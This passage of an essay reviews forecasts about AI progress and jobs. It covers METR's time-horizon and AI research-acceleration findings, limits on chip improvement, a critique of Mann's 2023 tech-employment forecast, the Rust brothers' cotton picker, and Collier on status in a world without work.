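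Cotra (2026), who had joined METR by then, gives that count in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and calls the benchmark nearly saturated. In January she had guessed that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and in March she raised this to more than 100 hours. She also warned that METR might struggle to write tasks hard enough to measure horizons that long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, have since reported that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, puts the doubling time on METR's original chart at four months. The updated chart adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are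 still improving exponentially.

### From tests to real work

An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of someone's job. METR's human testers were skilled but new to each task, so they took longer than people who already knew the project would have. The tasks were also mostly in software and had clear measures of success, which much paid work lacks. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when it graded their work as a whole instead of using automatic checks.

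OpenAI's own records provide similar evidence. According to Newsroom America, the company reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. People disagree about how to interpret the gap. It also doesn't settle the forecast about routine errors, because work at OpenAI is harder than booking a flight.

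Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates how large the gap is at an 80% success rate. Task lengths extrapolated from METR's work are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Those in the *AI 2027* scenario are more than 110 times both. The gap is also widening, because OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than either projection implied.

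AI models are also weak at judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff scored AI-designed evaluations and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But their judgment is improving too. METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations a year earlier and rates the newest "borderline above the bar".

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

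Cotra worried about what happens inside the companies, and outsiders now know a little more about that. METR studied Anthropic in October 2026 with unusually deep access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's main finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase.

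The joint essay allowed for some acceleration before strong AGI, but not a dramatic one. The signatories never defined "dramatic", but a doubling must come close. However, readers can't check the estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence was also ambiguous.

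Mowshowitz considers METR's result several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline, while Naam thinks the same scenario is wildly too fast. Both could be right, because Mowshowitz is measuring how quickly new models improve and Naam is measuring how long a piece of real work a model can finish. That would be close to the situation Cotra feared, with fast progress inside the companies and much less visible outside them. Narayanan would still lack the evidence he asked for, since faster research doesn't show that companies are letting AI run teams or spend their money.

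### What if chips stop improving?

Progress in AI has also depended on better chips. In *The Transistor Cliff*, an essay in Asterisk's 2023 issue on AI, Sarah Constantin asks what would happen if that improvement stopped. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors (tiny switches) on a chip of a given price doubles about every two years. Constantin argues that the law had already failed on price, because the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011.

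Transistor size has limits as well. Heat can randomly switch a small enough transistor on or off, and Constantin expected chipmakers to reach that point with silicon by about 2030. Chipmakers also etch circuits with light, which can't produce details much finer than its wavelength. One industry expert expected them to reach that limit around 2029. Stacking transistors in layers could still make chips perhaps ten times denser by 2030, and specialized designs might help further.

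In Constantin's most pessimistic scenario, memory speed limits AI training. Over 20 years, processors had become 90,000 times faster, but the speed at which they could fetch data from memory had risen only 30-fold. A six-month training run already involved about two and a half months of moving data. Constantin calculates that if that time could at most double, the computing power in a training run could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040, whereas the trend pointed to 631-fold growth by 2030. Constantin writes that such a world "looks like getting GPT-5 in 2040". (The threefold and 17-fold figures match the growth in memory speed alone, so letting the time double should roughly double them.)

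METR published its measurements of GPT-5 in August 2025, so the scenario was wrong as a forecast of products. Its account of hardware may still hold, because a model's name doesn't show how much computing power went into it. Constantin had also pointed out that making models bigger was only the simplest way to improve them, and that better methods could even accelerate progress. One such method, reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and gets rewarded for success, has since driven much of the improvement in coding and mathematics.

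## What happens to jobs: a 2023 forecast and the 2026 issue on work

Mann, like Constantin, put a date on his forecast in the 2023 issue. In *AI Isn’t Coming for Tech Jobs—Yet*, he predicted that American employment in "computer and mathematical occupations" would grow by 5.5% between 2023 and 2025. Mann is a cybersecurity architect who also forecasts for a group called Samotsvety. He took the category from the Bureau of Labor Statistics so that anyone could check the result. It covers software developers as well as network administrators, statisticians and other technical staff.

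### How Mann reached 5.5%

Mann first estimated what would happen without language models. Tech jobs had grown by an average of 2.6% a year for two decades, which comes to about 5% over two years. He cut this to 4% because interest rates were high and tech companies had been laying people off.

He then estimated three long-run effects of language models and how much of each would arrive by 2025. The amount by 2025 depended on two numbers. The first was adoption, the share of developers who would use a language model for most of their professional programming. About 1.2 million people had signed up to try GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot. Mann guessed that half of them used it for work and a quarter were American, which meant about 3.5% of American developers had adopted it by mid-2022. He assumed adoption would reach 10% by mid-2023. If it then followed the path of smartphones, slow at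 first and then very fast, it would reach between 35% and 75% in 2025. He used the midpoint, 55%.

The second number was integration, meaning how far firms would have changed their plans and staffing for the new tools. People in these occupations stay in a job for four years on average, and Mann took that as the time a firm needs to change its habits. Two years is half of that, or 50%, but he lowered the figure to 35% because organizations move slowly. Multiplying 55% by 35% gives about 19%, the share of a long-run effect that would show up by 2025.

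| Effect of language models | Long-run change in jobs | Share arriving by 2025 | Change by 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper code makes more projects worthwhile | +5% | 55% × 35% | +1% |
| New industries hire technical staff | +10% | 35% | +3.5% |
| Firms need fewer developers | −15% | 55% × 35% | −3% |

Adding these to the 4% baseline gives 5.5%.

The first and last rows start from an estimate that language models make developers 25% more productive. GitHub had reported that its tool let developers code 55% faster, and Mann thought they spent about 45% of their time coding. Four people could then do the work of five, and each piece of work would cost 20% less. Economists estimate that demand for labor rises by 0.15% to 0.7% for each 1% fall in its cost. Mann chose 0.25%, near the low end, because demand for well-paid workers tends to respond less to cost. A 20% fall in cost would then raise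 demand by 5%.

He based his forecast of job losses on bank tellers. He estimated that cash machines could do 60% of a teller's work and would eventually eliminate 45% of teller jobs, or 0.75% of jobs for every 1% of the work. At that ratio, if language models could do 20% of a developer's work, 15% of developer jobs would eventually go.

### Where the growth comes from

Mann's three effects cancel out in the long run (5% plus 10% minus 15%). Language models add jobs by 2025 in his forecast only because the new industries arrive sooner than the losses. He discounted the new industries' effect for integration but not for adoption, reasoning that a company built around language models uses them by definition. But its customers still have to adopt its products. With both discounts, new industries would add about 2% instead of 3.5%, and the forecast would fall to 4%, the same as without language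 models.

The 10% behind that row rests on a single analogy. Machine-learning roles had grown to about a tenth of developer roles, so Mann supposed that companies using language models might eventually support a tenth of tech jobs too. But a share of jobs doesn't show how many jobs were added. When a company moves a web developer to its machine-learning team, the share of machine-learning roles rises and total employment doesn't change. If the new industries only drew people from old ones, Mann's remaining numbers would give growth of about 2%, and language models would be reducing employment.

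Mann's estimate of extra demand is also too high. The elasticity measures how much more *work* firms will buy when work gets cheaper. If they buy 5% more work and each developer does 25% more, they need 16% fewer developers, but his two rows for existing firms add up to a fall of only 10%. Correcting this lowers the forecast for 2025 by about one point.

Mann's bank-teller comparison may attribute too many job losses to cash machines. The machines came into wide use in the late 1970s, but teller employment peaked in 2007, the year the iPhone went on sale, and online and mobile banking probably explain a good part of the decline. The delay of about thirty years also fits badly with his assumption that firms adjust in about four. His other historical case also suggests slower adjustment, since American manufacturing job losses began to accelerate only about a decade after firms took up outsourcing.

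### How to score it

Scoring the forecast requires the bureau's figures for May 2023 and May 2025, but comparing them would be less conclusive than it appears. The bureau bases each year's estimates on three years of survey responses, so some responses count toward both years, and it cautions against using the estimates to measure change over time. If firms suddenly changed which kinds of workers they hired in 2025, the published figures would reflect it only gradually.

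Mann also gave no range around 5.5%, so it is unclear how large an error would count as a miss. Clancy and Besiroglu at least put probabilities on their views. Language models account for only 1.5 points of Mann's forecast, about as much as Mann subtracted from the baseline for interest rates and layoffs. A recession or a hiring boom could easily hide an effect of that size.

A correct total also would not show that Mann was right about the speed of adoption. If every developer had adopted language models and every firm had finished reorganizing by 2025, his long-run effects would have arrived in full and largely offset each other. That would leave growth of 2 to 4%, depending on whether one multiplies the effects, as he does in a footnote, or adds them. Slow adoption and complete adoption therefore lead to similar totals, even though far more people would have lost or changed jobs with complete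 adoption.

Mann's forecast covered only the language models of 2023, which he treated as tools for writing code faster. Even if such a tool cut coding time to zero, a developer who spends 55% of the day on other things could do at most 1.8 times as much work. METR found that by early 2026 the best models could sometimes complete whole software tasks that take skilled people many hours. Mann had allowed for something like this in a less formal outlook for 2030, in which he thought demand for human developers might reach a tipping point and start to fall.

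### Who gains and who loses

A national total also hides differences between workers. Srinivasa Desikan (2026) argues in *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires* that the developers who benefit from AI tools tend to be senior and from the Global North (the richer countries). In India, about six million people, roughly 1% of the workforce, work in information technology. AI is well placed to take over much of their work for foreign clients, such as software development and payroll. According to The Economist's *India’s IT sector is surviving artificial intelligence* (2026), the industry was holding up in August, but AI was making life harder for many graduates.

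Both things can happen at once if firms keep their experienced staff but hire fewer beginners. New graduates notice right away, but total employment changes slowly because only a small part of the workforce is new in any year. The drop in hiring could therefore have almost no effect on the answer to Mann's question.

It could also miss losses abroad. An American company that needs less programming might end a contract in Bangalore before it dismisses anyone in Seattle, and the bureau counts only the job in Seattle. Lower Indian wages weaken the incentive to cut Indian jobs first, since replacing a lower-paid worker saves less money. David Oks's essay in Issue 15 covers India's rise as a supplier of office work to foreign companies, and how AI could affect the people who do that work.

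### The socialists who automated cotton picking

In *Rust and Boll*, the price of labor also determines when the machines arrive. Matthews tells the story of the Rust brothers' cotton picker partly as a warning to AI companies, and compares John Rust to Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Matthews describes both as technically gifted men with strong moral convictions who each founded a company with a sibling to improve society.

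Cotton was much harder to harvest by machine than wheat. A reaper can cut down the whole wheat plant, but a cotton picker has to pull delicate fibers out of dozens of pods, called bolls, which often open at different times. Between 1850 and 1930, hundreds of inventors tried suction tubes, electrically charged belts and rows of teeth. A better idea was to use spindles that reached into the bolls like fingers, but the cotton had to stick to them. John Rust remembered from picking cotton as a boy that dew made it cling to his fingers, so he and his brother wet the spindles.

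When a 1935 article made the machine famous, Southern newspapers panicked. The *Jackson Daily News* wanted it and its plans sunk in the Mississippi. E.H. Crump, the political boss of Memphis, urged Tennessee to ban such machines. Much of the alarm was openly racist, because white editors feared what the many black pickers would do without work.

The Rusts also worried about the pickers, and for better reasons. John was a socialist who had run for the Senate in Texas as a Communist and won 114 votes. He and Mack offered control of marketing to the Southern Tenant Farmers Union, which couldn't afford to accept. They asked state and federal governments to help introduce the machine and to spend part of the profits on insurance for disabled and elderly people. They also considered leasing it only to planters who paid a minimum wage, limited working hours, gave up child labor and allowed collective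 bargaining. They dropped the idea after a reporter for *Harper's* pointed out that planters would look for another machine without those conditions.

Their last plan was a nonprofit foundation, set up in 1938, that would own the patents and the company's stock. It would spend the profits on retraining and relief for displaced workers, and nobody would earn more than ten times the pay of the lowest-paid employee. In 1936 John had told a Communist newspaper that the foundation's help would be "mere drops in the bucket".

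The foundation never owned the invention, and there were no profits to share. The brothers planned to build six machines for the 1939 harvest but didn't finish in time. One machine did some picking late in the season, which revealed serious faults. Their picker could impress reporters for a day but couldn't last months in the fields, the same kind of gap between capability and reliability that Narayanan describes in AI. By 1940 the brothers were broke.

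Two years later, International Harvester unveiled a picker with barbed spindles. John had once considered barbs but decided they would never let go of the cotton. He redesigned his own machine and licensed it to other manufacturers. By 1953 they had made about 3,500, while International Harvester had sold 8,857.

### Had the workers already left?

The disaster that the Rusts and the newspapers feared didn't happen, Matthews argues, because most of the workers had left before the machines came. The departures began after the Agricultural Adjustment Administration, a New Deal agency, started paying farmers to grow less in 1933. Cotton planters then needed fewer workers and dismissed their tenants. In the Mississippi Delta, the share of cropland that tenants farmed fell from 81.9% in 1930 to 58.2% in 1940. Matthews cites an estimate by the economic historians Briggs Depew, Price Fishback and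 Paul Rhode that a 10% rise in payments to a farm led to 1.4 to 1.9% fewer sharecroppers there.

Then the war took men into the army and drew other workers into factories. In Mississippi, the rate for picking 100 pounds of cotton, about what a typical picker gathered in a day, nearly doubled from 57 cents in 1940 to $1.10 in 1941. By 1948 it was high enough for International Harvester's machine to pay for itself, which required a rate of $2.50. Inflation explains some of the rise, but $2.50 in 1948 was worth about $1.45 in 1940 prices, still more than twice the 1940 rate.

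This is good evidence about the order of events. Higher wages elsewhere drew people off the land, and planters bought machines to replace workers they could no longer hire cheaply. Matthews is less convincing on how gentle the change was. The tenants whom planters dismissed in the 1930s suffered much of what people feared the machine would cause, but earlier and for a different reason. The law encouraged planters to share their government payments with tenants, but they rarely did. Even after all those departures, many pickers were still working in 1948, before machines took over the Louisiana harvest, and wage figures that stop that year can't show how they fared afterward.

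A firm may replace workers with a machine because the workers get more expensive or because the machine gets cheaper. Farms adopted the mechanical cotton picker mostly because workers got more expensive, as they had better jobs to go to. AI is getting cheaper and more capable, while developers' alternatives stay the same or get worse because the same models can do other office work. Developers who are replaced therefore don't have better jobs to go to, as the cotton workers did.

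Many people suggest that office workers move into the building trades. Introducing Jesse Smith's essay on how the trades really work, Asterisk's editors note that practically everyone who gives this advice has a white-collar job. The trades involve the kind of physical work that Clancy expected to be hard to automate. But they employ far fewer people than offices do, so if many office workers moved into them at once, they would push down the wages that made the trades attractive.

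### Do idealists have to win first?

Matthews draws one main lesson from the story, that a company that loses can't achieve anything. Anthropic has used a similar argument to justify less strict safety policies, saying that if it went too far alone "we wouldn't be competitive". Matthews thinks the argument is sound but sees an awkward consequence, which is that if a company can do good only while it is winning, and high standards make winning harder, it will probably end up sacrificing the standards. Matthews concludes that for-profit companies can't achieve much social good that wouldn't have happened without them.

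The Rusts' standards don't seem to have caused their bankruptcy. They had given up the strict leases before they set up the foundation, and they failed because their machine wasn't durable and they ran out of money. The historian Donald Holley, whom Matthews quotes, also blames John's perfectionism about the design. The foundation and the pay limit may have put investors off, but Matthews offers no evidence of that. A ruthless company would also have had trouble in 1940, because hand picking was still so cheap.

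The abandoned leases are better evidence for Matthews's view, because competition did keep the Rusts from carrying out a good intention. But planters could have escaped the Rusts' conditions only by buying from someone else. If the law had imposed the same conditions on every manufacturer, International Harvester would have had no advantage. The Rusts recognized this when they asked for government help, so their story is at least as much an argument for regulation as a reason to give up on idealistic companies.

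### Life without paid work

The pickers Matthews writes about and the developers Mann writes about mostly need another job. In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, from the same issue, Collier asks what people will do if AI is better at every job and there are none left to move to. A common answer is that people will still have their relationships. The economist Alex Imas, for instance, expects work to survive in a "relational sector", where customers want a human. Collier thinks this is probably right and finds it alarming.

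The argument rests on three groups of people who didn't look to work for status. The aristocrats at Versailles had wealth and leisure, and spent their time on gossip, intrigue and disputes about rank. The duc de Saint-Simon, the most famous of their memoirists, spent years on questions such as what magistrates could wear on their heads in front of dukes. The second group, rich women in a Midwestern city in the 1980s, sat on charity boards and raised money. Susan Ostrander, a sociologist who studied them, found that about a third disliked this work but felt obliged to do it. One woman said the work gave her a satisfying "illusion of being useful".

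The third group was the Italian American working class of Boston's West End, whom the sociologist Herbert Gans lived among in 1957 and 1958. The men had jobs but didn't care much about them. Life centered on evenings with relatives and a few old friends. It was warm and sociable, but West Enders bullied boys who did too well at school and distrusted anyone who tried to lead. They never managed to organize against the city's decision to demolish the neighborhood.

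In all three groups, a person's dignity depended on belonging, so people watched one another closely and excluded outsiders. Collier values paid work partly because it is impersonal. Someone can earn respect by doing a job well, regardless of their family or their neighbors' approval.

Other things could explain this pattern. Courtiers competed for favors that only the monarch could give, which would make most people scheme. The West Enders were poor, and Gans thought their distrust of bosses and politicians was mostly a rational response to how those people treated them. Collier acknowledges much of this and points out that modern society would start from a much saner place than Versailles. Retired people may be a closer comparison, since they no longer work but grew up expecting to earn respect through a job. Many fill their days without much intrigue.

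Collier also assumes that people will be rich once robots do all the ordinary work. They would be rich on average, but someone whose only asset was the ability to work would have nothing left to sell and would depend on the robots' owners, or on a government willing to tax those owners.
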